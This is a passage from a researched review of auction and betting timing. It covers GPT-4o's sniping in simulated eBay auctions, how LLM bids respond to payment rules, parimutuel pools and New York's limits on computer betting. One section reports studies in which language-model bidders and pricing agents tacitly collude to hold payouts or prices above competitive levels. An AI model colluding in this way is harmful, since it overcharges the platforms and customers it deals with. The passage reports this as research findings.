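They conclude that GPT-4o reproduces the human ordering of the two rules, with more last-minute bidding under a hard close. They draw no conclusion from the size of the difference, because they have no data on when people would bid in this ten-day game. Their other experiments support this caution. In sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who don't bid their true value usually bid above it. When GPT-4o's bid was more than 2 percent away from its true value, it was too low 81 percent of the time.

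The measure would also count a copy as a late bidder if it raised its maximum a little every day up to day 10, even though it had hidden nothing from the other bidders. Some of the 19 winners may have bid this way. But the same habit should have produced late winning bids under the soft close as well, so it can't easily explain the difference between the two rules.

### Whether waiting made sense

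Late bids in this simulation always arrived, so no bidder could profit from a rival's lost bid. The bidders also knew their own values, so no expert had knowledge to hide. This removed two of the reasons for sniping on eBay. The remaining reason was to beat rivals who bid in small steps. Under a hard close, those rivals could answer a bid on day 5 but not one on day 10.

Waiting was therefore a best response if the other copies bid in steps, which the daily choice between raising and holding may have encouraged. Shah and colleagues show that GPT-4o changed its timing when the closing rule changed, but they do not report whether late bidders earned more than early ones.

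### Reasoning about timing or recalling advice about eBay

GPT-4o was trained on internet text that very likely included advice to snipe on eBay and may have included Roth and Ockenfels's comparison of eBay with Amazon. Since the instructions named eBay, GPT-4o could have bid late without working out why this might help.

The soft-close result counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that the models had merely learned to bid late on eBay. The soft-close instructions also described an eBay auction and differed only in an added paragraph about extensions, so such a model would have bid late under both versions. Adding a rule also doesn't seem to be enough on its own to change outcomes. In an earlier version of the study, Shah and colleagues tried a hidden reserve price, a minimum that the seller keeps secret, and found no detectable effect.

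However, GPT-4o might have recalled that soft closes deter sniping, since discussions of sniping often mention them. The added paragraph might also have discouraged late bids simply by attaching a consequence to them. Telling GPT-4o to keep its value private could also have made it less willing to bid early under either rule.

The copies did not learn their timing by trial and error, because they carried nothing over from one auction to the next. GPT-4o also showed no improvement when Shah and colleagues ran 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions and told the bidders the results after each round. GPT-4o either worked out when to bid from the instructions or learned the habit in training. Running the same auction under an invented name would help show which, but the published experiment used only the eBay name.

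Shah and colleagues collected the models' written plans but based no claims on them, and a second study by some of the same researchers supports that decision. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared what four models wrote with what they bid in sealed-bid auctions where the winner paid the second-highest bid. When a plan named an amount, the bid nearly always matched it, but the explanations were a poor guide to why bids changed.

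In one test, Zhu and colleagues told the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay. The average distance between bid and value fell from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars, though the models didn't repeat the point in any of their 600 plans. In another test, they asked the models to consider the worst case for each bid. The share of plans that included a worst case rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids hardly changed. So checking whether a plan mentions a rival's lack of time to reply would not prove whether this consideration determined when the model bid.

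### Bidding the same way under different payment rules

Zhu and colleagues also found direct evidence of a habit that persists regardless of the rules. Their auctions had three bidders, each with a random value between 0 and 49 dollars, and each bidder wrote a short plan and then made one sealed bid. For GPT-4o, they compared three payment rules, under which the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, and collected at least 3,600 plans for each. Their tests of the other three models were smaller, with between 150 and 330 plans per rule.

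The payment rule should have a large effect on bids. A winner who pays their own bid gains nothing unless they shade it, or bid below their value. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, shading can only lose them the item. If the winner pays the third-highest bid, the price is lower still, so it makes sense to bid above value. The first row of the table gives the equilibrium for three bidders, and the other rows give the models' average bids, all as multiples of the bidder's value.

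| | Winner pays highest bid | Winner pays second-highest bid | Winner pays third-highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, three bidders | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

GPT-4o wrote that it would bid below its value in 66, 68 and 60 percent of its plans under the three rules. In effect, it used a strategy suited to the first rule under all three. Gemini's plans also favoured bidding below value under every rule. Gemma's plans repeatedly mentioned the danger of overpaying, and Claude's were more mixed.

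This habit makes GPT-4o's match with human orderings less impressive. A main finding of Shah and colleagues is that GPT-4o, like people, strays further from equilibrium when the winner pays the highest bid than when the winner pays the second-highest. But a model that always bids around 85 percent of its value will produce the same ordering, because 85 percent is closer to the correct bid in the second-price auction (100 percent) than in the first-price auction (67 percent). The difference between the two errors is larger still when each is measured as a percentage of the correct bid. GPT-4o's errors can therefore follow the same ordering as people's without having the same causes. This could also be true of its match with people on the closing rules.

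GPT-4o largely ignored the payment rule, but it did respond to the closing rule. A possible explanation is that the closing rule links an action directly to a consequence, because a bid on the last day keeps the auction open. To see why the payment rule matters, a bidder has to compare outcomes across many possible rival bids. Zhu and colleagues found that models did much better when they faced a rising price and only had to decide whether to stay in. GPT-4o's average bid there was $0.50 below its value, compared with $3.30 below in the sealed-bid auction. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, since neither study varied the closing rule and the payment rule together.

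### What newer models might do

Nobody appears to have repeated the closing-rule experiment with a newer model. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tests small reasoning models on bidding problems built from eBay closing prices, but leaves out proxy bidding. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but they bid for simulated customers, which is a different problem.

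Newer models make far fewer mistakes in simple auctions. Shah and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, in sealed-bid auctions. When bidders knew their own values, it bid almost exactly as theory recommends. It still made substantial errors when the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only a rough estimate of that value. In an auction with a rising price, it stated the best strategy immediately and never completed the step-by-step procedure. A model like this might enter its full value on the first day of an eBay auction whatever the closing rule, so it wouldn't show the difference between closing rules that GPT-4o did. But bidding early isn't always best on eBay, so using the sealed-bid strategy there could be a mistake.

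Zhu and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact value when the payment rule was described in the usual way. When they instead described the payment as a "price to win" set by the highest bid from any other player, its bids were off by an average of $8.70, even though the winner still paid the second-highest bid. Sonnet 5 often derived the correct formula for an auction in which winners pay their own bids, then applied it to this one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Sonnet 5 seems to have solved a familiar problem instead of the one it was given, which suggests that more capable models can also recall an answer without checking that it fits the rules.

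### Coordinating by waiting in Dutch auctions

In a Dutch auction, the price changes until somebody accepts it, so a bidder decides only when to commit. The price starts high and falls if the auctioneer is selling, but it can start low and rise if a platform is buying a service. Each bidder then wants to wait for a higher payout but risks losing the job to a rival who accepts sooner.

Tolety (2025), in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, studied language models that decided when to accept a platform's posted payouts in repeated Dutch auctions. Although the models could not communicate, they obtained payouts above the competitive level when there were few bidders. Competition returned as the number of bidders grew.

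Tolety derives a threshold for when this kind of collusion can last. A standard textbook calculation shows why the number of bidders matters. Suppose n couriers compete for a delivery that would cost any of them 10 dollars to make. They all wait until the offer reaches 20 dollars, and chance decides who gets the job, so each expects to gain 10/n per round. A courier who accepts just before the others gains almost 10 dollars once, but everyone then stops waiting and future gains disappear. Write δ for the chance that another round follows. Continuing to wait is a best response if

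(10/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two couriers can keep this up if there is at least a 50 percent chance of another round. Five need an 80 percent chance and ten need 90 percent, because each has a smaller share of the future gains to lose.

Tolety found that some models coordinated by accepting at a focal point, a moment that stands out enough for each bidder to expect the others to choose it. Others coordinated by waiting patiently, in line with the incentives in the theory. The patient strategies, and the return to competition when there were more bidders, are better evidence that the models respond to incentives than late bidding on eBay is, because advice about these auctions is much less common than advice about eBay. Coordinating on a focal point may require less reasoning, since bidders that run on the same model may favour the same moment.

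Tolety describes the results as the first evidence, to the author's knowledge, of tacit collusion among language models acting as bidders. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) had already studied the question by putting pairs of language models into repeated auctions where the winner paid its own bid, a setting in which simpler learning programs collude. Unlike Tolety's bidders, which chose when to accept, those models chose how much to bid.

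Studies of language models that set prices also find that patience matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that valued future profits kept prices 57 percent above the competitive benchmark, while two short-sighted agents ended up 29 percent below it. When the patient pair received a simple instruction to avoid collusion, their prices also fell to 29 percent below the benchmark. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that similar models can sustain high prices or move towards competitive ones depending on how they are deployed, including how they enter their prices. Tolety argues that changing the market's structure, for instance by adding bidders, can do more to prevent collusion than limiting the models' capabilities.

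## Betting pools whose odds are set at the close

Unlike an eBay bidder, who can cap the final price without knowing it, someone who bets in a parimutuel pool normally has no such cap. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets*, point out a further difference. A bid in an open auction binds the bidder only until somebody tops it, but a bet in a pool stays in force whatever others do later and counts towards the odds everyone receives.

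Those odds follow from a short formula. Write W for the total stakes, Wᵢ for the stakes on horse i and τ for the fraction that the operator deducts. If horse i wins, each dollar on it pays

(1 − τ) × W/Wᵢ.

The payout, which includes the returned stake, therefore depends only on the deduction τ and the horse's share of the pool. With a 20 percent deduction, a horse with 16 percent of the pool pays 0.8/0.16, or 5 dollars per dollar bet. A bet makes money on average only if the horse's share at the close is less than (1 − τ) times its chance of winning. Later bets on the same horse lower the payout, and later bets on other horses raise it.

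*Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process for Horse Race Betting* (Sugawara and Mori, 2025) reproduces the betting record of a ten-horse race in Japan in 2008. The last four columns give the displayed payout per yen for four of the horses.

| Time before the start | Share of the final pool | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 | Horse 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 38% | 2.4 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 8.0 |
| 4 minutes | 70% | 2.4 | 4.9 | 16.1 | 8.2 |
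| Final odds | 100% | 2.4 | 5.3 | 17.0 | 7.9 |

Ten minutes before the start, most of the money had not yet been bet. The board showed odds of 6.4 on horse 2, but someone who backed it then would have received 5.3 if it had won. A bet on horse 3 would have paid more than the board showed, and the odds on the favourite did not change.

### Why a bettor cannot make the odds a condition

According to the New York Racing Association's *Horse Race Betting FAQ*, betting closes when the starting gate opens, but the final odds appear only after the race has started, because the system still has to count last-minute bets from sites across the country.

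A bettor might still want to bet on a horse only if it pays at least 5 dollars per dollar bet. The odds depend on which bets the operator accepts, so the operator cannot check one bettor's condition separately from another's. Suppose a pool with a 20 percent deduction holds 1,000 dollars, including 150 on one horse, which would pay 5.33. Two bettors each want to stake 10 dollars on that horse if it pays at least 5. It would pay 5.05 with one of these bets in the pool, but only 4.80 with both. Ordinary racetrack pools avoid the problem by refusing conditional bets.

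Some betting services sell a feature that sounds similar. AmWager's *Conditional Wagering* describes one that checks the displayed odds every ten seconds and sends the bet once the odds meet the customer's conditions. Most competing systems, according to AmWager, check only once, at a time the customer chooses. Both kinds of system check the odds only before sending the bet, so the customer is as exposed as any other bettor to changes in the odds caused by later bets.

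### Bettors with the same information bet early

Ottaviani and Sørensen studied two reasons for choosing when to bet, with a separate model for each. The first model has a few large bettors who all have the same information, and the second has a great many small bettors who each have different information.

To see how the large bettors behave, suppose the public has staked 1,000 dollars on each of two horses, A and B, and the operator deducts 20 percent. Two informed bettors both know that A has a 75 percent chance of winning. A pays 1.60 at this point, so the first dollar staked on it has an expected return of 0.75 × 1.60, or 1.20. But each further dollar lowers the payout on all the dollars already there. If the informed bettors stake M dollars on A between them, a bettor who contributed m of those dollars has an expected gain of

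m × [600/(1,000 + M) − 0.4].

The gain disappears when M reaches 500. If one bettor has staked r, the other's best response is to stake √(1,500 × (1,000 + r)) − (1,000 + r), which shrinks as r grows. The table shows results for one informed bettor, two who bet at the same time, and two who bet in turn.

| | Stakes on A | Expected gains | Payout on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One informed bettor | 225 | 20.2 | 1.45 |
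| Two, betting simultaneously | 159 and 159 | 8.8 and 8.8 | 1.41 |
| Two, one after the other | 231, then 128 | 9.6, then 5.3 | 1.39 |

This game has the same structure as the quantity market in the first section, with stakes in place of output and the payout in place of the price. The leader bets more than it would in simultaneous play, which makes A less attractive, so the follower bets less. A single bettor earns 20.2 from the public's misplaced money, but two competing bettors earn only 17.5 between them, or 14.9 if one leads.

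The leader benefits only because it cannot take its money back. Once the follower has staked 128, the leader could raise its expected gain to 10.6 by cutting its bet on A from 231 to 173. A follower who knew that the leader could withdraw those 58 dollars would not hold back. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that nobody can cancel, and note that tracks restrict cancellation to prevent manipulation. But the restrictions would not always stop the leader in this example. NYRA lets customers with account cards cancel win bets of up to 500 dollars at its self-service terminals until the race begins.

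If both bettors can choose when to bet, they will not both wait for the close, because either could then raise its expected gain from 8.8 to 9.6 by going first. In one equilibrium, both bet at the start and stake 159 each. Neither gains by waiting to see the other's stake, since it has already predicted that stake correctly. In another, one bets 231 first and the other follows. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, with any number of such bettors, either all of them or all but one bet in the first period.

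The proof assumes that the bettors share all their information, so an early bet reveals nothing. It also assumes that each bets only once and can see who has already bet, though Ottaviani and Sørensen think they could drop these restrictions on timing without changing the result. A more important assumption seems to be that all the public's money is already in the pool and everyone knows how much there is. In the Japanese race above, most of the money arrived in the last ten minutes. If the public put another 200 dollars on A after both informed bettors had committed, the leader's expected gain of 9.6 would become an expected loss of about 3.5.

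Ottaviani and Sørensen offer the result as an explanation for why people bet a good deal of money long before the close, even though they would learn more by waiting. Some of this early money could come from large bettors racing to use the same public information. But many people bet early because it suits them, and a pool's total stakes don't show how much money came from each group.

### Bettors with private information wait

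Suppose that only one of the two large bettors knows A's chance is 75 percent. The other thinks it is 50 percent and so will not bet, because the expected return is only 80 cents per dollar. If the informed bettor waits until nobody can respond, it can stake 225 and expect to gain 20.2. If it bets early and its rival infers the 75 percent from the bet, it can expect to gain 9.6 at best. Hiding the information is therefore worth 10.6, compared with the 0.8 gained by leading rather than betting simultaneously when both bettors had the same information.

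Ottaviani and Sørensen's other model has so many small bettors that no single bet affects the odds. In a pool with 1,000 dollars on each horse, a 1-dollar bet on A lowers its payout only from 1.60 to 1.5992, so a small bettor gains nothing by betting before the others. Each bettor has a private signal about the race and can stake one unit on either horse or stay out. A public board shows the total bet on each horse after every period, and everyone knows when betting will close.

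In this model, all the informed bettors can wait for the last period in equilibrium. If some of them bet earlier and backed A more heavily when A was the better horse, chance would average out across so many bettors, and everyone who had waited could tell from the board which horse was going to win. They would then back that horse until doing so stopped being profitable or they ran out of money. An early bettor would receive the same final odds on the winning horse as they did, but would lose the stake if they had chosen the wrong one. Waiting would therefore have been at least as good for every early bettor, and better for anyone not completely certain of the winner.

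The proof uses a crowd so large that it reveals the winner, but the reasoning also applies to smaller groups. If others take an early bet on A as good news about A, they bet more on A and less on B, and both changes lower the early bettor's payout. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, informed bettors may place some bets early if one horse is very underbacked, but only in a pattern that reveals nothing about the winner.

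Mutual waiting on eBay depended on some late bids getting lost, but every bet in the pool arrives. Bettors wait because all bets on a horse receive the same final odds, whenever they were made. In an ordinary financial market, a buyer who acts before the price rises keeps the lower price, and Ottaviani and Sørensen cite theoretical work in which competition between many informed traders leads them to trade almost immediately.

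The models don't cover a large bettor with private information, who has reasons both to lead and to hide what they know. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave that case to future research. In the example above, hiding is worth far more than leading, but that would change if the rival already knew most of what the bettor knew.

### How late betting biases the odds

Favourites are the horses with the most money bet on them, and longshots are those with the least. At most racetracks researchers have studied, bettors lose much more per dollar on longshots than on favourites, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) measured it using all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at 100/1 or longer, which pay a profit of at least 100 dollars per dollar staked if the horse wins, lost about 61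 percent of the money staked. Betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5 percent, and betting at random lost 23 percent.

Simultaneous late betting can produce this bias even if every bettor reasons perfectly. Suppose the same pool, with 1,000 dollars of public money on each horse and a 20 percent deduction, now has 1,000 informed bettors with a dollar each. Nobody knows which horse is better, but each bettor has a private estimate of A's chance. The estimates range evenly from 0 to 100 percent and are correct on average, so bettors tend to have higher estimates when A is going to win.

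Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula for this case gives a cutoff of about 72 percent. Bettors who put A's chance of winning above 72 percent back A, those who put it below 28 percent back B, and the rest stay out. If A is going to win, about 477 bettors back A and 77 back B. A closes with 58 percent of the pool and pays 1.38. If B is going to win, the figures are reversed. The horse with 58 percent of the pool wins every time, although someone who read that share as its chance of winning would expect it to lose often.

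The bettors did not know how many others would back the same horse. If they had known, they would have realised which horse was going to win, and all 1,000 would have backed it. Its share would have risen to two-thirds and its payout would have fallen to 1.20. But bettors learn the final odds only when it is too late to bet. The bias is extreme here because the final pool reveals the winner. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain that it becomes milder if luck also affects the race.

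In the same example, a bettor who relies on the displayed odds can mistake a bad bet for a good one. Before the informed money arrives, the board shows 1.60 for A. A bettor who gives A a 65 percent chance would calculate an expected return of 0.65 × 1.60, or 1.04, and might bet. But if A is going to win, other informed bettors will back it too, and it will pay only 1.38. The expected return is therefore 0.65 × 1.38, or about 0.90. The calculation has to use the payout the bettor will receive if the horse wins, which late informed money makes lower than the average payout.

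The large bettors in the earlier example also leave the odds biased. When both stake 159, A has only 57 percent of the pool despite its 75 percent chance of winning, because each bettor stops before using up the profit. A dollar bet on A then returns $1.05 on average, while a dollar bet on B returns 46 cents.

Private information does not always push the odds in this direction. In *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) found that the direction and size of the bias depend on how much private information the bets contain relative to noise. Suppose two horses are equally likely to win as far as the public knows, and each bettor has an independent tip that is right 60 percent of the time and bets a dollar on it. If seven out of ten bettors back A, it has 70 percent of the pool but an 84 percent chance of winning, so the favourite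 is a good bet. If two out of three back A, it has 67 percent of the pool but only a 60 percent chance, so the favourite is a bad bet. Nobody has private information in lotteries that use a pool, and Ottaviani and Sørensen's earlier paper gives this as the reason the bias runs the other way there.

### Taste for risk and misjudged probabilities

Other explanations concern the bettors rather than the timing of their bets. Some economists think bettors enjoy risk and accept a worse average return for a small chance of a large win. Others think bettors misjudge probabilities. In laboratory studies, people have trouble telling small chances from tiny ones, so bettors may bet almost as much on a horse with a 1 in 200 chance as on one with a 1 in 50 chance.

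Either theory can match any pattern of average returns on win bets, given the right assumptions about bettors' tastes or errors, so Snowberg and Wolfers turned to more complicated bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order. Win bets at odds between 4/1 and 9/1 all lose about 18 percent on average. If misjudgement causes the bias, bettors judge these horses about equally well, so an exacta on a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse should lose about the same in either order. If a taste for risk causes it, bettors should accept a worse return on the riskier order, with the 9/1 horse first. Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudgement explained the prices of these bets better.

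That result weakens the explanation that bettors have a taste for risk, but it is less helpful in telling whether they misjudge probabilities or have private information. Snowberg and Wolfers treat Ottaviani and Sørensen's private-information theory as one of several that have the same implications as misjudged probabilities.

The pool theory has more difficulty explaining the bias in Britain, where Snowberg and Wolfers also found it, because their British odds came from bookmakers, whose customers know their odds when they bet. For such markets, Ottaviani and Sørensen point to a separate explanation by the economist Hyun Song Shin, in which bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves against customers with inside information. Private information could therefore cause the bias in both settings, but through different mechanisms. The pool theory has the advantage of also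 explaining why informed money arrives late, which theories based only on tastes or errors do not.

### Late money in Japanese racing

A better test would compare horses that reached the same final odds by different paths. If late bets contain private information, a horse whose odds shortened at the end should be a better bet than one whose odds did not.

Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, tested this with data from every Japan Racing Association race from 2004 to 2023. The latest version, from July 2026, covers more than 63,000 races and nearly 900,000 horse starts. The association deducts 20 percent from its win pools and takes no bets that depend on the final odds. Betting closes one minute before the start on its main online system, two minutes before at the track, and five minutes before by telephone. In a typical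 race, about a quarter of the money was in the pool 20 minutes before the start, and nearly half arrived in the last five minutes.

They measured the return on each horse as its final odds if it won and zero if it lost. They then estimated how this return varied with the final odds and the percentage change in the odds over the last five minutes, allowing for differences between years, tracks, grades of race, jockeys and types of horse.

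| | Final odds only | Final odds and late change |
|---|---|---|
| Final odds, per unit | −0.0014 | −0.0010 |
| Change in odds over the last five minutes | not included | −0.3386 |

In the first column, horses whose final odds were ten units longer returned about 1.4 yen less for each 100 yen staked, which is the usual favourite–longshot bias. In the second column, among horses with the same final odds, one whose odds had fallen by 10 percent in the last five minutes returned about 3.4 yen more per 100 than one whose odds had stayed the same. This estimate is nearly nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Including the late change also reduced the estimated effect of final odds by more than a quarter, so part of the apparent bias is related to when the money arrived.

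The association was strongest close to the start of the race. When Hanyu and colleagues measured the change over the last 10, 15 and 20 minutes instead, the estimate shrank to −0.156, −0.095 and −0.062. Late falls in the odds went with especially high returns when they reversed an earlier rise. Among horses with final odds of 20 whose odds fell by 10 percent in the last five minutes, the return was about 8 yen higher per 100 yen bet if the odds had risen by 10 percent in the previous five minutes than if they had fallen by 10 percent.

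Even so, a 3.4-yen advantage is small compared with a deduction of 20 yen per 100. Hanyu and colleagues also calculated that someone who spread money across the horses in the same proportions as the late bettors would have made a profit in 5.4 percent of races. Someone who copied the pool as it stood five minutes before the start would have made a profit in 3.9 percent.

Both figures are low because of the payout formula. If a horse has a share s of the final pool and a share λ of a portfolio's money, the portfolio returns 0.8 × λ/s when the horse wins, so it makes a profit only if λ is more than 1.25 times s. Suppose a horse attracts 20 percent of the early money and 30 percent of an equal amount of late money, finishing with 25 percent of the pool. If it wins, the late portfolio gets back 96 yen per 100 and the early one 64, so the late bettors lose money as a group even though they were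 much better at picking the winner. The figures of 5.4 and 3.9 percent do not measure how often individual bettors won, because the association does not publish individual bets.

The results give little reason to think a bettor could have profited by following the late money. Nobody can see all of the last five minutes' betting until it is too late to bet. When Hanyu and colleagues grouped horses by odds that were visible at the time, and looked at movements that had finished before the last five minutes, the differences in returns were much weaker.

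Some of their other results also fit the idea that private information causes the bias. The bias was weaker on wet or otherwise poor tracks, where knowledge about a horse should be a less reliable guide, and it may even have reversed on the worst tracks. A taste for risk or a general tendency to misjudge small chances would not obviously depend on the state of the track. The idea fits less well with another result. When Hanyu and colleagues split the races at the median share of money bet in the last five minutes, about 47 percent, late changes in odds were about half as informative above the median as below it. They suggest that races with more late money attract more late bettors with weak information, but they cannot confirm this because their data do not show who considered betting and stayed out.

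Late money might also do better because of news that reaches everybody in the last few minutes, such as a horse looking nervous before the start. Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge this possibility for late betting in general, but argue that public news would not produce the favourite–longshot bias.

The Japanese results also cast doubt on the common shortcut of treating final odds as the horses' true chances. Sugawara and Mori took this shortcut in their study of 3,450 Japanese races. They divided bettors into herders, who back each horse in proportion to its current share of the pool, and informed bettors, who back it in proportion to its final share. They estimated that by the time the pool was half full, about 20 minutes before the start, nearly all the new money came from informed bettors. But this means only that the new money already matched the final odds, and Hanyu and colleagues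 found that two horses with the same final odds can have different prospects.

Hanyu and colleagues then simulated races in which bettors had private information but no taste for risk and no tendency to misjudge probabilities. They applied a standard method for estimating bettors' preferences from final odds to the results. The best-fitting model was one in which bettors misjudge probabilities, although none of the simulated bettors did. Earlier studies that relied on final odds may therefore have mistaken the effects of late private information for errors of judgement.

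### Limit odds and uncertain closing times

Pools can accept conditional bets if the operator calculates all the bets and odds together. *Enhanced parimutuel wagering*, a patent document, describes a pool in which bettors can set limit odds, and the operator fills their bets only if the final odds meet the limit. The operator may also fill part of a bet. In the earlier example with two 10-dollar bets and a limit of 5, it could accept about 5.95 dollars from each, and the horse would pay exactly 5. In 2002, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs began running pool-based auctions for options on economic statistics, using a design that allowed limit orders.

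Limit odds guarantee a minimum payout, but they do not protect a bettor from others who know more. In the earlier pool with 1,000 small informed bettors, A pays 1.38 if it is going to win and 1.90 if it is going to lose. If one extra bettor, who gives A a 65 percent chance, could set a limit at the break-even payout of 1.54, the operator would fill the bet only when A was going to lose. Final odds in real pools reveal less about the winner, but the danger is the same. Long final odds mean that other informed bettors stayed away, so a bettor who faces such rivals should set a limit above the break-even payout for the bettor's own estimate.

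An operator could instead make the closing time uncertain, as in a candle auction. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect that some informed bettors would then bet before the actual close, which would let others learn from their bets and make the final odds reflect more of what bettors knew. They also discuss laboratory pools that Charles Plott, Jörgen Wit and Winston Yang closed at random moments. Some participants held their money back, gambling that betting would stay open longer. Some profitable bets were never made, and some favourite–longshot bias remained.

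Updating the odds more often would do less to change the incentive to wait. Keeneland, a racetrack in Kentucky, refreshes its odds every five seconds in the last two minutes, according to its *Our Commitment to the Wagering Experience*. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, informed bettors wait until it is too late for others to see their bets on the board and respond. A faster board moves that moment nearer to the close, which favours bettors who can place a bet within seconds.

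## New York's limits on late computer betting

Professional teams that bet by computer are the bettors best equipped to use the last seconds before a pool closes. American racetracks call this computer-assisted wagering, or CAW. Hegarty (2026), in *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions*, cites racing officials who say the teams account for 15 to 30 percent of the pools at many major tracks.

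A team's program estimates the chance of each result, compares its estimates with live data from the pool, and bets where the payout looks too high. Most of these programs can send hundreds of bets per second. Before betting, the program also has to work out how far its own money will lower the payout. If others have staked W dollars in total and w on a horse with a chance p of winning, and the operator deducts a fraction τ, a stake of m dollars has an expected gain of

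m × [p × (1 − τ) × (W + m)/(w + m) − 1].

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 dollars, including 1,500 dollars on one horse, and the deduction is 20 percent. The board shows a payout of 5.33 dollars per dollar bet, and the program estimates that the horse has a 25 percent chance of winning. The program's most profitable stake is about 285 dollars, which lowers the payout to 4.61 dollars and has an expected gain of about 43 dollars.

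That stake is right only if nobody bets afterwards. If others then put 500 dollars on the same horse, the payout drops to 3.78 and the program's expected loss is 16 dollars. If it had waited until the 500 dollars were in the pool, it would have staked only about 62 dollars, with an expected gain of 1.50 dollars. This is why, as Hegarty reports, nearly all the programs hold their bets until the horses are loading into the starting gate. Betting late also hides what the teams know, which is a reason for any informed bettor in a pool to wait.

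An ordinary bettor who backed the horse when the board showed 5.33 gets 4.61 if it wins. The teams also receive large rebates for betting so much, an advantage unrelated to timing. With a 10 percent rebate, a bet that returns 95 cents on the dollar makes a 5-cent profit.

### A cutoff for fast bettors

The New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs the Aqueduct, Belmont Park and Saratoga racetracks, was the first American racing organisation to restrict when computer betting programs could bet. Its first rule took effect on July 28, 2021 and covered only the win pool. The teams responded by no longer betting in that pool at all, according to *NYRA puts restrictions on win pool for computer-assisted wagering programs* (Hegarty, 2021).

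NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, announced a wider limit at a conference in December 2025. According to the association's statement, *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026), computer-assisted betting had to stop one minute before the scheduled start from February 5, 2026, in every pool without an existing restriction. The win pool kept its existing two-minute cutoff, and two bets on the winners of several races stayed entirely closed to the programs.

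Some press reports put the new cutoff at two minutes. TrueNicks' *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes* (2026) explains that the countdown changes from 2 to 1 when 1 minute and 59 seconds remain. The same rounding probably explains why reports from 2021 described the win-pool cutoff as three minutes. Slower bettors have about three minutes to bet after the computer bettors are cut off, because the horses still have to load and betting closes only when the gate opens.

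Reports also disagree about the starting date. The limit took effect on February 5, as planned, but NYRA suspended it the next day to upgrade the betting system. TDN, a racing newspaper, quoted NYRA as saying it expected to restore the limit on February 11, the next day of racing. NYRA measures its results from that date.

The rule limits how fast a team can bet after the cutoff. NYRA counts betting as computer-assisted when it exceeds six bets per second, so a team may continue if it slows down. The Daily Racing Form's *Global Symposium on Racing* (2025) notes that the rule does not limit the size of a bet.

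Six bets per second is slow for a program betting on exactas. A ten-horse race has 90 possible exactas, one for each ordered pair of first and second horses. A program that puts a different stake on each needs 15 seconds at the permitted speed, compared with less than a third of a second at 300 bets per second. By the time it finishes, the odds it used may be out of date. The limit is less of an obstacle to a team making one very large bet on one combination.

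### Calmer odds in the exacta pools

NYRA published its first results on May 29, 2026, using a volatility index it had developed with the Thoroughbred Racing Protective Bureau, which the racetracks' trade association owns. The index measures the average deviation in odds changes across all the horses in a race, and zero means no change. In the exacta pools, the index averaged 5.95 in January and 2.59 from February 11 to May 25, a fall of 56 percent.

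Over the same period, the programs' share of all stakes fell from 20–22 percent to 12–13 percent. About 20 teams had been betting in New York, and two accounted for most of the decline. DRF's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reports that these two left the pools entirely. But TDN's *With Guardrails In Place, CAW Play At NYRA Has Fallen* quotes O'Rourke as saying on the same conference call that no team had left altogether and that some were "dramatically down".

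Most of the remaining teams' bets now arrive just before the cutoff, which in effect gives fast bettors an earlier hard close to snipe at. Unlike a soft close, which reopens the bidding for everyone, the cutoff lets only slower bettors respond. Quite a few teams also keep betting after the cutoff, at six bets per second.

O'Rourke said betting had changed most in the pools whose odds the public can see, possibly because the teams "don't want to show their hand". That would fit the theory of information leakage, since a bet made three minutes before the gate opens gives others time to copy it.

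An early bet can leave a bettor exposed to people who bet later, as one did on the first day of the new rule. About a minute before the win-pool cutoff, one computer team put $206,700 on the first race at Aqueduct in three bets, DRF reported. The three bets, which all lost, raised the payouts on other horses, and anyone who thought the team was wrong could still bet on those horses.

### How much money the rule cost

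Total stakes at NYRA's winter meeting, from January 1 to March 29, fell 23.9 percent from a year earlier, or $61.1 million. The programs accounted for only 5 of those 23.9 percentage points, or roughly $13 million. The rule was in force for just over half of the meeting, and bad weather cancelled nine days of racing. Betting across the United States also fell 7.11 percent in the first quarter, according to TDN (2026).

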